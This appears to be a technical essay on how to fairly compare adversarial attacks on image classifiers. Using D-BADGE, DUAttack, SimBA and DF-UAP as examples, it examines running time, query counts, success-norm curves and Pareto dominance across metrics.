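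The last term covers everything else, such as drawing a random direction, rescaling the perturbation and moving images to the graphics card. For D-BADGE this is little work, but some attacks run a second neural network between queries. *Score-based Black-box Attack via Adversarial Condition Guided Diffusion Model* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) reports times for two image-specific attacks that use a diffusion model, which turns noise into an image in many steps. With a budget of 360 queries on the same card, one attack took 10.3 seconds per image and the other, Latent-HSJA, took 50.8. Latent-HSJA has to run the diffusion model's remaining steps for every candidate image. Doubling the budget added 1.9 seconds to the first attack and 44.3 to Latent-HSJA.

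### Seconds per update in the D-BADGE comparison

Dividing each attack's time by its number of updates gives the time per update, here in milliseconds:

| Attack | Queries per update | ResNet18 | Swin-T |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP | uses gradients | 208 | 629 |
| SimBA | 1 to 2 | 6.3 | 18.9 |
| DUAttack | 512 | 185 | 232 |
| D-BADGE | 512 | 42 | 71 |

D-BADGE and DUAttack made equal numbers of updates and queries on ResNet18, but D-BADGE took 6,541 seconds and DUAttack took 28,852, a difference of 143 milliseconds per update. DUAttack's arithmetic can hardly account for this difference, since it involves only a few simple operations on a small image. The cause is more likely in the code, such as slow transfers between the CPU and GPU.

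Another possible explanation for the gap is that DUAttack's code recomputed the clean labels. In Wu and colleagues' algorithm, DUAttack compares the label of each perturbed image with the label of the clean one. Recomputing the clean labels for both candidate perturbations would double the passes through the network. Judging by D-BADGE's running times at different batch sizes, this would add only about 33 milliseconds, less than a quarter of the gap. It would also contradict Yu and colleagues' statement that the two attacks used the same number of queries.

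The results on the other four networks don't show why DUAttack takes longer. If the only cause were a fixed amount of extra work per update, DUAttack would take the same number of seconds longer than D-BADGE on every network, but the gap ranges from 16,538 seconds on VGG19 to 25,239 on Swin-T. If DUAttack only sent more images through the network, it would take a constant multiple of D-BADGE's time, but the multiple falls from 4.4 on ResNet18 to 3.3 on Swin-T. Both causes may contribute. Yu and colleagues do not describe their DUAttack code, so the fourfold difference in time is weak evidence that D-BADGE is the faster algorithm.

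SimBA has the fastest updates because each one takes only one or two queries, but it made only 160 to 320 queries per second to ResNet18, compared with about 12,200 for D-BADGE. Each SimBA step on an image depends on the result of the previous step, so it cannot run all the steps for one image at once. However, attacks on different images are independent, so SimBA could process several hundred test images in parallel. Its 6.3 milliseconds per update suggest that it processed one image at a time.

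SimBA's measured time on ResNet18 is 18 times as long as D-BADGE's, but at D-BADGE's throughput SimBA would be the faster of the two. Its estimated 19 to 38 million queries would take between 1,600 and 3,100 seconds, less than half of D-BADGE's time. A real implementation would probably fall somewhat short of that throughput, because fewer images remain to be attacked as the attack succeeds.

DF-UAP also processes the images one by one, and each of its updates is a complete run of DeepFool, which computes gradients for several classes. Such a run takes somewhat less than the 208 milliseconds per update, because that figure includes the time DF-UAP spends checking images that its perturbation already fools, and these checks do not count as updates.

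### Why 512 times the queries took five times as long

The batch-size experiment shows how much throughput depends on the number of images per batch. All six runs made about 200,000 updates on ResNet18. The last two columns are calculated from Yu and colleagues' running times and the two queries per image in each update.

| Images per batch | Time (seconds) | Milliseconds per update | Queries per second |
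|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2,931 | 14.7 | 140 |
| 32 | 3,069 | 15.3 | 4,200 |
| 64 | 4,132 | 20.7 | 6,200 |
| 128 | 5,485 | 27.5 | 9,300 |
| 256 | 8,679 | 43.4 | 11,800 |
| 512 | 15,225 | 76.2 | 13,400 |

The largest batch used 512 times as many queries per update as the smallest but took only 5.2 times as long. A graphics card has thousands of processing units that can work on many images at once, and a single small image leaves most of them idle. Going from 1 to 32 images therefore added less than 5% to the time. At 256 images the card was close to its capacity, and doubling the batch to 512 added 75%.

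The two largest batches are enough to estimate the terms of the model. Their updates differ by 512 queries and 32.7 milliseconds, or about 15,600 queries per second. That leaves 10.7 milliseconds per update for work that does not depend on the number of images. With these two values, the model comes within 9% of the measured times for batches of 32, 64 and 128 images. The 10.7 milliseconds includes the time needed to start a pass through the network as well as D-BADGE's own computation.

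The time per update can reveal a setting that a comparison leaves out, such as the batch size. The March version of D-BADGE made 312,000 updates in 7,893 seconds, or 25 milliseconds each, although it also passed every image through the network twice per update. This is close to the time for batches of 128, and 800 passes through the training images in batches of that size would give exactly 312,000 updates. The August version made half as many updates, each with twice as many images, so both versions probably used the same total of about 80 million queries.

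An attack that needs more queries can also finish sooner if it sends them in parallel. *GreedyPixel* (Wang, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes an image-specific, score-based attack that changes one pixel at a time. For each pixel, it tries all eight combinations of raising or lowering the three colour values by the full limit, and it sends the eight queries together. On CIFAR-10, it averaged 1,997 queries and 1.8 seconds per image, while an older attack, MCG, averaged 745 queries and 3.7 seconds.

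Duwe and colleagues ran four decision-based attacks on an Nvidia H100, allowing each 30,000 queries per image. On ImageNet, their own attack, DACES, took 25 seconds, and the slowest, (1+1)-CMA-ES, took 301. DACES usually creates 23 candidate images at a time, while (1+1)-CMA-ES creates one. DACES was three times as fast as the runner-up, CGBA, on ImageNet, but on the much smaller images of CIFAR-100 the two took 23.6 and 23.8 seconds.

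### Local and remote victim models

All these times are for a victim model on the researcher's own machine. An attacker querying a remote service cannot speed up the service's hardware, and the service may limit queries per second.

At 100 queries per second, D-BADGE's 80 million queries would take a little over nine days, compared with less than two hours on the local card. DUAttack's queries would take just as long. Even if all its extra time on ResNet18 were spent on its own computation, it would finish only about six hours after D-BADGE, a difference of 3%. SimBA would need between 2.2 and 4.4 days for the 10,000 test images, so it would finish before both. GreedyPixel would also lose its speed advantage over MCG, since its 1,997 queries would take 20 seconds and MCG's 745 would take 7.5.

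A rate limit also changes the best batch size. On the local card, D-BADGE with 32 images per batch took about a third as long as with 256. Under a rate limit it would take an eighth as long, because each query would take the same time regardless of batch size.

A service that doesn't limit the number of queries can still be slow to respond. If each response takes 0.1 seconds, D-BADGE would wait about 4.3 hours over its 156,000 updates, because it can send all 512 queries for an update at once. SimBA sends its roughly 28 million queries one after another, so it would wait more than a month unless it attacked many images at the same time.

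For a remote model, the query count is the most useful figure in a paper, because dividing it by the service's rate limit gives the shortest possible attack time. The number of updates also helps estimate the time when each answer is slow to arrive and the attack can send all the queries for one update together. Measured seconds apply only to a local model running on similar hardware with the same code.

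### One computation or one per image

Yu and colleagues time each attack over the whole test set, so the size of that set affects how SimBA ranks against the universal attacks. As with queries, there is a break-even point. If a universal attack takes T seconds and an image-specific attack takes t seconds per image, they take equally long for

n = T / t

images. On ResNet18, SimBA needs 12.0 seconds per image. It takes as long as D-BADGE for about 540 images, as long as DUAttack for 2,400 and as long as DF-UAP for 7,650. The test set of 10,000 images therefore makes all three universal attacks look faster than SimBA. With 1,000 images, SimBA would beat DUAttack and DF-UAP, and with 500 it would be the fastest of the four.

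On the five networks, D-BADGE and SimBA break even in time at about 220 to 570 images, but in queries only at 15,000 or more. The gap is due to SimBA's low throughput. If the card processed SimBA's queries as fast as D-BADGE's, the two break-even points would be about the same.

*Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (Awad, Elhady and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of this formula that also subtracts the reusable attack's time per image. Its attack, Tricker, trains a neural network once to alter AI-generated images so that a detector takes them for real photographs. After training, Tricker takes 0.013 seconds per image. The paper compares it with two attacks that compute a new perturbation for every image. Against the slower of the two, the break-even point is 608 images on a detector where that attack takes 15.78 seconds per image, and 7,956 on one where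 it takes 0.37 seconds.

Readers can do this calculation if a paper reports one-time training hours and seconds per image separately, as *DUNE* (2026) does. The paper proposes a way to protect photographs against face swaps. An older method, AMT-GAN, takes only 0.20 seconds per image but almost 16 hours of training. DUNE takes 3.67 seconds per image and needs no training, so it is faster overall for fewer than about 16,500 images.

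Between two universal attacks, the number of images makes no difference to the ranking. *Improving Generalization of Universal Adversarial Perturbation via Dynamic Maximin Optimization* gives these times for perturbations computed on VGG16:

| Attack | Time | Average ASR |
|---|---|---|
| SPGD | 28 min | 60.91% |
| AT-UAP | 1 h 13 min | 61.18% |
| SGA | 1 h 29 min | 67.10% |
| DM-UAP | 2 h 21 min | 69.81% |

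The paper calls the extra time negligible because anyone can reuse the finished perturbation. That is reasonable for an attacker whose victim model stays the same, though a new model may require a new computation. But the possibility of reuse does not help a reader judge the algorithms. DM-UAP took five times as long as SPGD, and the table does not show how SPGD would perform with that much time. AT-UAP took 2.6 times as long as SPGD and gained only 0.27 percentage points, which suggests that more time alone doesn't guarantee much improvement.

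### Hardware, software and stopping rules

A faster GPU speeds up some attacks more than others. Chen, Cheng and colleagues timed the same attacks on an Nvidia L40 and a newer Nvidia Blackwell card, with ResNet-50 as the model. On the L40, NatADiff took 90.3 seconds per image, longer than APA-SG (87.3) and APA-GC (82.9). On the Blackwell card, NatADiff took 41.4 seconds, less than APA-SG (47.8) and APA-GC (46.6). A difference of less than 10% between attacks on one GPU may therefore not hold on another.

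The gap between a graphics card and an ordinary processor is much larger. DACES took 4,332 seconds per image on a processor, about 170 times its average on the H100. Duwe and colleagues ran it on a processor to compare it with HSJA, an older attack whose code does not easily run on graphics cards. HSJA took 4,743 seconds, which is less than 10% longer than DACES took on a processor but about 190 times the DACES average on the H100.

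Software settings can also affect run time. By default, AIRLABkhu's D-BADGE code uses deterministic algorithms, which make runs repeatable but can be slower than nondeterministic ones. Users can choose how often the code measures the success rate during the attack. One measurement on 10,000 test images would take about 0.64 seconds at 15,600 queries per second. Repeating it after each of the 800 passes would add about 510 seconds, or 8% of D-BADGE's reported time on ResNet18. Yu and colleagues do not state whether their times include these measurements.

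Results tables rarely include the time spent choosing settings. In a 2025 project at the Technical University of Darmstadt, Senih Avdovic and Stefan Ulbrich compared the 2016 universal attack with SingularFool on four newer networks. SingularFool did better with very few training images, but it often needed extensive, time-consuming tuning. If an attack takes two days to tune and ten minutes to run, only someone who can reuse the settings can generate a perturbation in ten minutes.

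The time also depends on when the attack stops. D-BADGE and DUAttack ran for a fixed number of updates, so halving that number would have roughly halved the time, perhaps with little loss of success. Dai and Shu (2019), in *Fast-UAP*, instead measured how long the 2016 algorithm and their faster variant took to reach a chosen fooling rate, running both on the same machine with no other jobs. To reach 60% on DenseNet-121, the 2016 algorithm took about 5,100 seconds and the variant about 1,500. The 2016 algorithm never reached 80% on three of their seven networks, so there are no times to compare for that target on those networks.

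*AttackBench* (Cinà et al.) avoids most of these problems by limiting the number of passes through the model instead of the seconds. A paper that reports seconds should name the device, the batch size and the stopping rule, and say whether the time includes model loading and evaluation. *Latent Transfer Attack* (2026), for example, times each attack on 100 random images with a batch size of 1, names the GPU, and gives the standard deviation as well as the mean. For black-box attacks, a paper should also report the number of queries and the victim model's throughput, measured without the attack. A reader can then subtract the query time from the total to find the attack's own computation time, and recalculate the total for a different model or a rate-limited service.

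## Comparing success rates when the norms differ

A larger perturbation usually fools a classifier on more images, so an attack can have a higher success rate because its method is better or only because its perturbation is larger. In one comparison in the DUAttack paper, the norm decides which attack ranks higher. Wu and colleagues computed perturbations on VGG16 and added them to ImageNet photographs given to another network, ResNet50. DUAttack succeeded on 43.14% of images, and PGD, a white-box attack that computes a separate perturbation for each image by taking repeated gradient steps, succeeded on 39.74%.

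DUAttack had a slightly higher success rate than PGD, but its perturbation had an l2-norm of 3,912, almost four times PGD's 1,008. When its norm was 1,123, still 11% more than PGD's, DUAttack succeeded on only 7.99% of images, a fifth of PGD's rate. The ranking also reversed on CIFAR-10. DUAttack succeeded on 90.35% of images with a norm of 13.27, against PGD's 72.38% with a norm of 2.60, but its rate fell to 53.26% when its norm was 3.28.

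Wu and colleagues reduced DUAttack's norm to make the comparison with image-specific attacks fairer. The 43.14% comes from their table of universal attacks and the 39.74% from their table of image-specific attacks. Combining the two tables without looking at the norms would give the wrong ranking.

### The success–norm curve

Let S(ξ) be an attack's success rate when the norm of its perturbation is limited to ξ. The success–norm curve plots S against ξ. If success means a changed label, the curve starts at zero, because an unperturbed image keeps its label. For an ideal attack, the curve never falls, because every perturbation allowed under a low limit is also allowed under a higher one. A results table usually gives one point on each attack's curve, and these points may be at different norms.

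Yu and colleagues measured five points for D-BADGE under l2 limits. Their table doesn't name the victim model, but ResNet18 is the paper's default.

| l2 limit | Largest single change | ASR | Gain over the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 11.48 | 53.63% | |
| 300 | 16.66 | 74.81% | 21.18 points |
| 400 | 24.58 | 83.66% | 8.85 points |
| 500 | 27.95 | 87.46% | 3.80 points |
| 600 | 36.17 | 88.47% | 1.01 points |

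Each extra 100 units of norm raises the success rate by less than half as much as the previous 100. The success rate has to level off eventually, because its practical ceiling is 90% with ten classes. D-BADGE always scales its perturbation to the full limit, so the limits in the first column are also the norms of the final perturbations.

The curve shows which attack succeeds on more images at the same norm, and which needs a smaller norm to reach the same success rate. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà and colleagues complain that some papers report success at a fixed limit and others report the median perturbation size, which makes the papers' results incompatible. For an image-specific attack that looks for the smallest perturbation, both numbers come from the same curve, because the median size is the norm at which success reaches 50%.

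### The ResNet18 results at equal norms

D-BADGE's curve makes it possible to estimate how it would have done on ResNet18 with perturbations as large as those of its rivals. DF-UAP's norm is 338.45, which lies 38.45% of the way from 300 to 400. A straight line between these two points gives D-BADGE a success rate of

74.81 + 0.3845 × (83.66 − 74.81) ≈ 78.2%

The same calculation for the other two attacks gives the following results. The last column shows the norm at which D-BADGE would match each attack's success rate.

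| Rival | Its l2-norm | Its ASR | D-BADGE's lead in the main table | D-BADGE at that norm | Lead at equal norm | Norm D-BADGE needs to match it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP | 338 | 73.99% | 11.9 points | 78.2% | 4.2 points | 296 |
| SimBA | 394 | 78.25% | 7.6 points | 83.1% | 4.8 points | 339 |
| DUAttack | 542 | 85.10% | 0.8 points | 87.9% | 2.8 points | 438 |

D-BADGE still leads all three, but its leads are now much more similar in size. DF-UAP, which seemed far behind, is now slightly closer to D-BADGE than SimBA is. The lead over DUAttack grows from less than a point to almost three because DUAttack had the larger perturbation.

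Differences in norm explain only part of these changes. At D-BADGE's norm of 409, the curve gives 84.0%, while the main table gives 85.88%. This 1.9-point gap lowers D-BADGE's lead over every rival, whatever the rival's norm. The lead over DF-UAP falls by 7.7 points, about 5.8 of which come from the difference in norm. The lead over SimBA falls by 2.8 points, less than one of which comes from the difference in norm, because SimBA's norm is only 4% below D-BADGE's.

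Straight lines also slightly underestimate a curve that bends as this one does. If it bends the same way between the measured points, D-BADGE could reach up to 81.3% at DF-UAP's norm. In *Adversarial Frontiers*, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) used the same kind of interpolation with ten measured points per model to reconstruct curves for AutoAttack, a standard set of image-specific attacks.

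A more serious problem is that the perturbations on D-BADGE's curve exceed the l∞ limit of 10 that applied to all four attacks in the main table. Even the smallest perturbation changes one value by 11.48. The re-reading therefore compares D-BADGE without this limit to attacks that had to stay within it.

D-BADGE seems to do worse under l2 limits, although the freedom they allow can in principle only help. Any perturbation that has an l2-norm of 409 and obeys the l∞ limit is also available to an attack with an l2 limit of 409. In a separate test, Yu and colleagues lowered the l∞ limit to 7 and still reached 82.27% on ResNet18. They don't report that perturbation's l2-norm, but we can estimate it from the main comparison, where D-BADGE's norm was between 72% and 77% of the largest possible on every network. The same share at a limit of 7 would be 280 to 300. With an l2 limit of 300, D-BADGE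 reached only 74.81%.

The l2 curve therefore probably understates D-BADGE's success rate with small perturbations. If D-BADGE's l2-norm rises in proportion to the l∞ limit, it would match DF-UAP's at a limit of about 8.3. Interpolating between the results at 7 and 10 gives a success rate of about 84.3% at that limit, ten points above DF-UAP's. D-BADGE's lead on this network at equal l2-norm is thus somewhere between four and ten points.

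A run with both limits, an l2-norm of 338 and no single change above 10, would narrow this range. *How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (2026) similarly adds a cap on single changes to attacks that restrict the l1-norm (the sum of the absolute changes), and lowers it to find where they start to lose much of their success. Over 18 combinations of attack and undefended model, the median of the lowest caps that retained 90% of success was 8/255. Large single changes seem to matter little for most of those attacks, but the attacks are image-specific and may differ from D-BADGE in this respect.

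### Does a lower norm show that an attack learns less well?

In the August preprint, Yu and colleagues again interpret D-BADGE's larger norm, compared with those of DF-UAP and SimBA, as a sign of "better learnability". This is somewhat reasonable, because an attack that failed on many images while using little of its l∞ allowance may have searched badly.

But if a larger perturbation raises the success rate, the difference in norm is a reason to discount D-BADGE's lead. And if a larger norm were a sign of better learning, DUAttack would be the best learner, because its norm on ResNet18 is 32% larger than D-BADGE's.

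DF-UAP and SimBA also keep their norms low by stopping as soon as they reach their goal. On images where SimBA succeeds, a low norm therefore means it needed few steps.

Better evidence for D-BADGE comes from cases where it succeeds more often with a smaller perturbation. It does so against DUAttack on all five networks and against SimBA on MobileNet v2, where D-BADGE reaches 88.06% with a norm of 398.89 and SimBA reaches 81.79% with 410.87. These comparisons need no interpolation, since correcting for size would only increase D-BADGE's lead.

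### The effect of size depends on the victim model

A correction for size that works on ResNet18 can be far too small on another network. Yu and colleagues ran D-BADGE on five convolutional networks under three l∞ limits:

| l∞ limit | ResNet18 | ResNet20 | VGG19 | MobileNet v2 | ResNeXt29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 82.27% | 72.82% | 38.63% | 84.95% | 86.58% |
| 10 | 86.96% | 85.51% | 68.94% | 88.49% | 89.03% |
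| 13 | 88.43% | 87.81% | 84.77% | 89.60% | 90.87% |

Raising the limit from 7 to 13 adds 6 points to the success rate on ResNet18 and 46 on VGG19. Between 7 and 10, each brightness level adds about 1.6 points on ResNet18 and 10 on VGG19. At a limit of 7, the success rate on ResNet18 is already close to its maximum, while the rate on VGG19 is still rising steeply.

For VGG19, accounting for the norms can change which attack comes out ahead. In the main comparison, D-BADGE succeeds on 63.53% of images and SimBA on 49.44%, but SimBA's average l2-norm is only 248.84. With an l∞ limit of 7, D-BADGE's l2-norm is probably close to 300, and its success rate is just 38.63%. That rate would presumably be even lower at SimBA's norm, putting SimBA ahead by more than ten points. However, SimBA has an easier task because it is image-specific and uses the victim model's scores.

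Against DUAttack on VGG19, correcting for the norm instead favours D-BADGE. D-BADGE leads by 3.9 points in the main table, although DUAttack's norm is 30% larger. To use as large a norm, D-BADGE would need an l∞ limit of about 13, where it reaches 84.77%, 25 points more than DUAttack. This comparison again allows D-BADGE larger changes to individual pixel values than DUAttack, but it shows that a small gap in success can be misleading when success rises steeply with the norm.

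The effect of the norm limit also depends on the dataset. On a small network for handwritten digits, D-BADGE has a success rate of 0.44% at a limit of 10, 12.61% at 33 and 87.51% at 99. Yu and colleagues attribute the higher limits to the contrast in these images, which are mostly pure black and white. Because the success rate stays near zero at low limits, an experiment confined to them would make nearly any attack look ineffective.

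### Why equal l∞ limits do not make attacks comparable

Most papers on universal attacks report success rates at a single l∞ limit and treat this as a fair comparison. *Comparative Evaluation of Recent Universal Adversarial Perturbations in Image Classification* (Weng, Luo and colleagues, 2023) lists 17 universal attacks, 11 of which use only an l∞ limit, and its own experiments use an l∞ limit of 10. An l∞ limit also caps the l2-norm, but attacks under the same limit can have very different l2-norms.

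The differences remain large in recent work. *Pareto-Improving Adversarial Attacks with Primal-Dual Regularization* (Dai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares seven image-specific attacks that compute perturbations on one model and transfer them to others, all with a limit of 16/255. Their average PSNR ranged from 25.57 to 28.61 decibels, which means the largest l2-norm was about 1.4 times the smallest. PGD had the smallest perturbations and succeeded on 32% of images. MDCSMEF reached 81% with a norm only about 6% larger, while MDCSMI had the largest norm and reached 47%. Perturbation size therefore can't explain most of the differences in success rate, but ignoring it would still favour some attacks.

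An earlier benchmark found PGD harder to notice than most stronger transfer attacks at this limit. Dai and colleagues instead compared the attacks at equal success rates. They lowered the stronger attacks' limits until those attacks, like PGD, succeeded on about 32% of images. The stronger attacks then produced better-quality images than PGD. PGD had seemed harder to notice only because the benchmark compared it with attacks that succeeded on far more images.

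They also propose a modification, ST, that discourages an attack from pushing many values to the limit. Adding ST to the MI-FGSM attack cut the l2-norm by about a quarter, while the success rate rose slightly from 42.86% to 44.19%. The largest single change generally stayed at the limit, so the l∞-norm alone would not have shown the improvement. To check that ST did more than weaken the attack, they ran MI-FGSM with and without it at limits from 2/255 to 32/255. ST gave better image quality at equal success rates throughout.

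### An attack built for another norm

An attack designed for an l2 limit may be at a disadvantage under an l∞ limit, because the smallest perturbation that crosses a boundary depends on the norm. In the two-class example from the description of DeepFool, w = (3, 4) and f(x) = 10. The perturbation with the smallest l2-norm that reaches the boundary is (−1.2, −1.6), which changes the second value more because it has more influence on the output. The one with the smallest l∞-norm lowers both values by the same amount, 10 / (3 + 4) ≈ 1.43.

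Suppose that no value may change by more than 1.5. The second step, (−1.43, −1.43), is within this limit and reaches the boundary. The first step exceeds the limit, and clipping it to (−1.2, −1.5) leaves the image short of the boundary, with f(x) = 0.4. DF-UAP has this problem under an l∞ limit because clipping its l2-minimal steps removes part of the change where it was largest.

The 2016 results for this algorithm show how much the choice of norm can matter. The figures are the shares of ImageNet validation images whose label changed:

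| Victim model | l2 limit of 2,000 | l∞ limit of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| CaffeNet | 85.6% | 93.3% |
| VGG-F | 87.0% | 93.7% |
| VGG-16 | 90.3% | 78.3% |
| VGG-19 | 84.5% | 77.8% |
| GoogLeNet | 82.0% | 78.9% |
| ResNet-152 | 88.5% | 84.0% |

On four of the six networks, the algorithm had a higher success rate under the l2 limit, although the l∞ limit allows almost twice the l2-norm. VGG-16 was the easiest network to fool under one limit and the second hardest under the other. The table doesn't prove that cutting off large changes caused the lower success rates under the l∞ limit, since the l2 limit also permits single changes above 10. But a ranking of networks, or of attacks, can depend on the norm.

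Perturbations also look different under different norms. *Generative Adversarial Perturbations* (2017) trains a neural network to produce universal perturbations and scales its output to fit the chosen limit. Under an l2 limit, the perturbation included a bird-like pattern in the top left of the image. Under an l∞ limit, it spread over the image and changed each pixel by the maximum allowed.

An attack's settings may also need to change with the norm. *Texture Re-scalable Universal Adversarial Perturbation* (2024) proposes an attack with an adjustable texture scale and tests six scales on four networks. The scale that usually worked best under an l2 limit was not the best under an l∞ limit. A researcher who copies a competing attack's settings from a paper that used a different norm could therefore underestimate that attack.

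In the D-BADGE comparison, DUAttack was tested under an l∞ limit of 10 but was designed for an l2 limit, so the result may understate its performance. D-BADGE uses l∞ limits by default, which could explain why it did worse than expected under l2 limits.

### Rescaling a perturbation is not recomputing it

Drawing a success–norm curve takes little computation if one perturbation is computed and then multiplied by different factors. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues did this on CaffeNet with a perturbation computed for a norm of 2,000. Their plot shows how well that perturbation works at other sizes, but not how well the attack would do if it computed a new perturbation for each norm limit.

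The best direction for a perturbation can depend on its norm. Suppose direction A fools 60% of images at a norm of 5 and 65% at 10, while direction B fools only 20% at 5 but 90% at 10. An attack with a limit of 10 should choose B. Shrinking that perturbation to a norm of 5 gives 20%, whereas a new search at that limit could find A and reach 60%. Similarly, enlarging A to a norm of 10 gives 65% when 90% is possible. A rescaled curve therefore tends to lie below the attack's true curve except at the norm for which the attack computed the perturbation.

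Waris Radji's small student project, *Universal Adversarial Perturbations: Efficiency on a small image dataset*, provides slight evidence of this. Radji rescales a perturbation computed for VGG-11 at a norm of 2,000 and compares it with two of the original 2016 perturbations, which were computed for other networks and other images. The three perform similarly at most norms, but Radji's does slightly better near 2,000. He suggests that it is specialised for that norm, though he admits that the difference may be negligible.

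Some attacks search for a direction rather than a perturbation of fixed size. One of Hogan and Kailkhura's two attacks finds, for each direction it tries, the smallest multiple that fools a chosen share of the images, and looks for the direction with the lowest such multiple. Rescaling is already part of such an attack, but a direction chosen to fool 90% of images may not be the best for fooling half of them.

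D-BADGE's l2 results come from separate computations. The largest change in the perturbation varies between 5.6% and 6.1% of the l2-norm across the rows of the table, whereas this fraction would be constant if Yu and colleagues had rescaled one perturbation. Hirano and Takemoto also computed new targeted perturbations for each norm. It is unclear whether Wu and colleagues ran DUAttack again for its result of 7.99% at a norm of 1,123 or shrank the perturbation they already had. If they shrank it, a new run might have done better, but it would have had to succeed five times as often to match PGD.

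### Why dividing success by the norm does not help

Dividing the success rate by the norm gives a fair comparison only if success grows in proportion to the norm, so that doubling the norm doubles the success rate. D-BADGE's success rate grows more slowly than that. Per 100 units of l2-norm, it is 26.8 percentage points at a norm of 200, 20.9 at 400 and 14.7 at 600. The ratio therefore makes the same attack look almost twice as good at a norm of 200, where it fools 54% of images, as at 600, where it fools 88%.

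When a curve flattens, the ratio rewards whichever attack happens to use the smaller perturbation. On ResNet18, it ranks the attacks as follows:

| Attack | ASR | l2-norm | ASR points per 100 units of norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-UAP | 73.99% | 338.45 | 21.9 |
| D-BADGE | 85.88% | 409.05 | 21.0 |
| SimBA | 78.25% | 393.52 | 19.9 |
| DUAttack | 85.10% | 541.77 | 15.7 |

DF-UAP ranks first, although even the lower of the two estimates puts D-BADGE's success rate four points above DF-UAP's at equal norm. On Swin-T, SimBA scores 19.8 points of success rate per 100 units of l2-norm and D-BADGE about 15, but SimBA fails on more than 80% of images.

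Dividing the success rate by the norm limit distorts comparisons most when success hardly depends on the norm. In the medical imaging study by Curl and colleagues, white-box attacks on convolutional networks succeeded on 93.1% to 94.1% of images at every l∞ limit from 2/255 to 32/255. Dividing by the limit would make the attacks at 2/255 look about 16 times as good as those at 32/255. If success rises slowly at first as the limit grows, the ratio can rise before it falls. For D-BADGE on VGG19, it is 5.5 points per brightness level at an l∞ limit of 7, 6.9 at 10 and 6.5 at 13, so a researcher could improve the score just by choosing the middle limit.

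Running every attack at several limits avoids these problems. *SDM* (2026) compares its image-specific attack with three others at six l∞ limits and six l2 limits. SDM has the highest success rate at all twelve, so its lead does not depend on which of these limits is chosen. However, it beats the next-best attack, APGD, by only about one percentage point or less.

The success–norm curves of two attacks can cross, and then neither attack is better at every norm. Scionis and colleagues found similar crossings when they ranked defended models by robustness to attack. Of 20 CIFAR-10 models, 17 moved by at least five places as the l2 limit varied.

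## Comparing attacks on several metrics at once

A success–norm curve combines two of the four metrics, but the attack with the better curve may need more queries or more time. A researcher can rank two attacks without weighing one metric against another only if one attack is at least as good as the other on all four metrics.

### When one attack dominates another

One attack dominates another if it is at least as good on every metric and better on at least one. On ResNet18, D-BADGE dominates DUAttack. Both made 156,000 updates, but D-BADGE had a higher success rate (85.88% against 85.10%), had a smaller l2-norm (409 against 542) and took less time (6,541 seconds against 28,852).

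D-BADGE has a higher success rate than DF-UAP and SimBA and needs fewer updates and less time, but it does not dominate them because its l2-norm is larger than DF-UAP's 338 and SimBA's 394. Neither of those two dominates the other, since SimBA has the higher success rate and DF-UAP is better on the other three metrics. D-BADGE, DF-UAP and SimBA therefore make up the Pareto front, the set of attacks that no other attack in the comparison dominates.

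D-BADGE again dominates DUAttack on all four of the other networks that Yu and colleagues tested. It also dominates SimBA on MobileNet v2, the only network where SimBA has the larger perturbation, but it never dominates DF-UAP.

Dominance doesn't depend on the size of a lead. D-BADGE's lead of 0.78 points over DUAttack on ResNet18 is within the variation between runs, so D-BADGE might no longer dominate if the experiment were repeated, although it would still be about four times as fast with a perturbation a quarter smaller. A lack of dominance is also poor evidence that two attacks are equally good, because if the four metrics were unrelated, one attack in a pair would dominate the other only one time in eight.

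The comparison also depends on the norm limit, because a lower limit can reduce both the success rate and the size of the perturbation. At an l∞ limit of 7, D-BADGE succeeded on 82.27% of images on ResNet18, more than DF-UAP or SimBA at a limit of 10. The l2-norm of its perturbation was probably between 280 and 300, below both of theirs. If this run took about as many updates and as much time as D-BADGE's run in the main comparison, D-BADGE at a limit of 7 dominates both attacks at a limit of 10.

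Replacing updates with queries changes some of the verdicts:

| Comparison | Counting updates | Counting queries |
|---|---|---|
| D-BADGE and DUAttack, all five networks | D-BADGE dominates | D-BADGE dominates |
| D-BADGE and SimBA, ResNet18 | D-BADGE leads on three metrics, SimBA on one | each leads on two |
| D-BADGE and SimBA, MobileNet v2 | D-BADGE dominates | neither dominates |
| D-BADGE and DF-UAP, ResNet18 | D-BADGE leads on three metrics, DF-UAP on one | DF-UAP has no query count |

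On MobileNet v2, SimBA used 14 to 29 million queries and D-BADGE used 80 million. With 32 images per batch instead of 256, D-BADGE would need about 13 million for 200,000 updates, slightly fewer than the lowest estimate for SimBA. Yu and colleagues tested that batch size only on ResNet18, so it is unclear whether D-BADGE would keep its lead in success rate on MobileNet v2.

A metric that measures different things for different attacks can also hide the fact that one attack dominates another. On VGG19, SimBA has a higher success rate than DF-UAP, a smaller perturbation norm and a shorter running time. The only metric on which DF-UAP does better is the number of updates, and each of its updates involves far more work than one of SimBA's.

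### Weighted scores and penalties

A researcher who wants a complete ranking can give each metric a weight. For success and norm, the simplest score is

score = success rate − λ · ‖v‖₂

where λ is the number of percentage points that one unit of norm is worth. On ResNet18, D-BADGE has the best score if λ is below about 0.168, and DF-UAP has the best score if it is higher. The data cannot determine which value is right, because λ expresses how much the researcher cares about size.

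SimBA does not come first for any value of λ, even though it is on the Pareto front. Its norm lies between those of DF-UAP and D-BADGE, and a straight line between their results gives a success rate of 83.3% at that norm, five points above SimBA's 78.25%. A weighted sum never ranks an attack first if it lies below such a line. Wang and colleagues mention this weakness and add that finding suitable weights takes extensive experimentation.

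Some attacks include the weight in the objective they optimise, as the CW attack does with its constant c. Wang and colleagues object to weighted sums and prefer a limit on the norm, but their own attack enforces the limit with a penalty, which again needs a weight. It scores each candidate perturbation by

fitness = Γ(v) − λ · max(0, ‖v‖ − ε)

where Γ(v) is the share of images that the model misclassifies and ε is the norm limit. Below the limit, the norm has no effect on the score. Above it, every extra unit costs λ. Suppose the limit is 50 and one candidate fools 40 of 64 images with a norm of 60, while another fools 34 with a norm of 50. The larger perturbation wins if λ is below about 0.009, and the smaller one wins otherwise.

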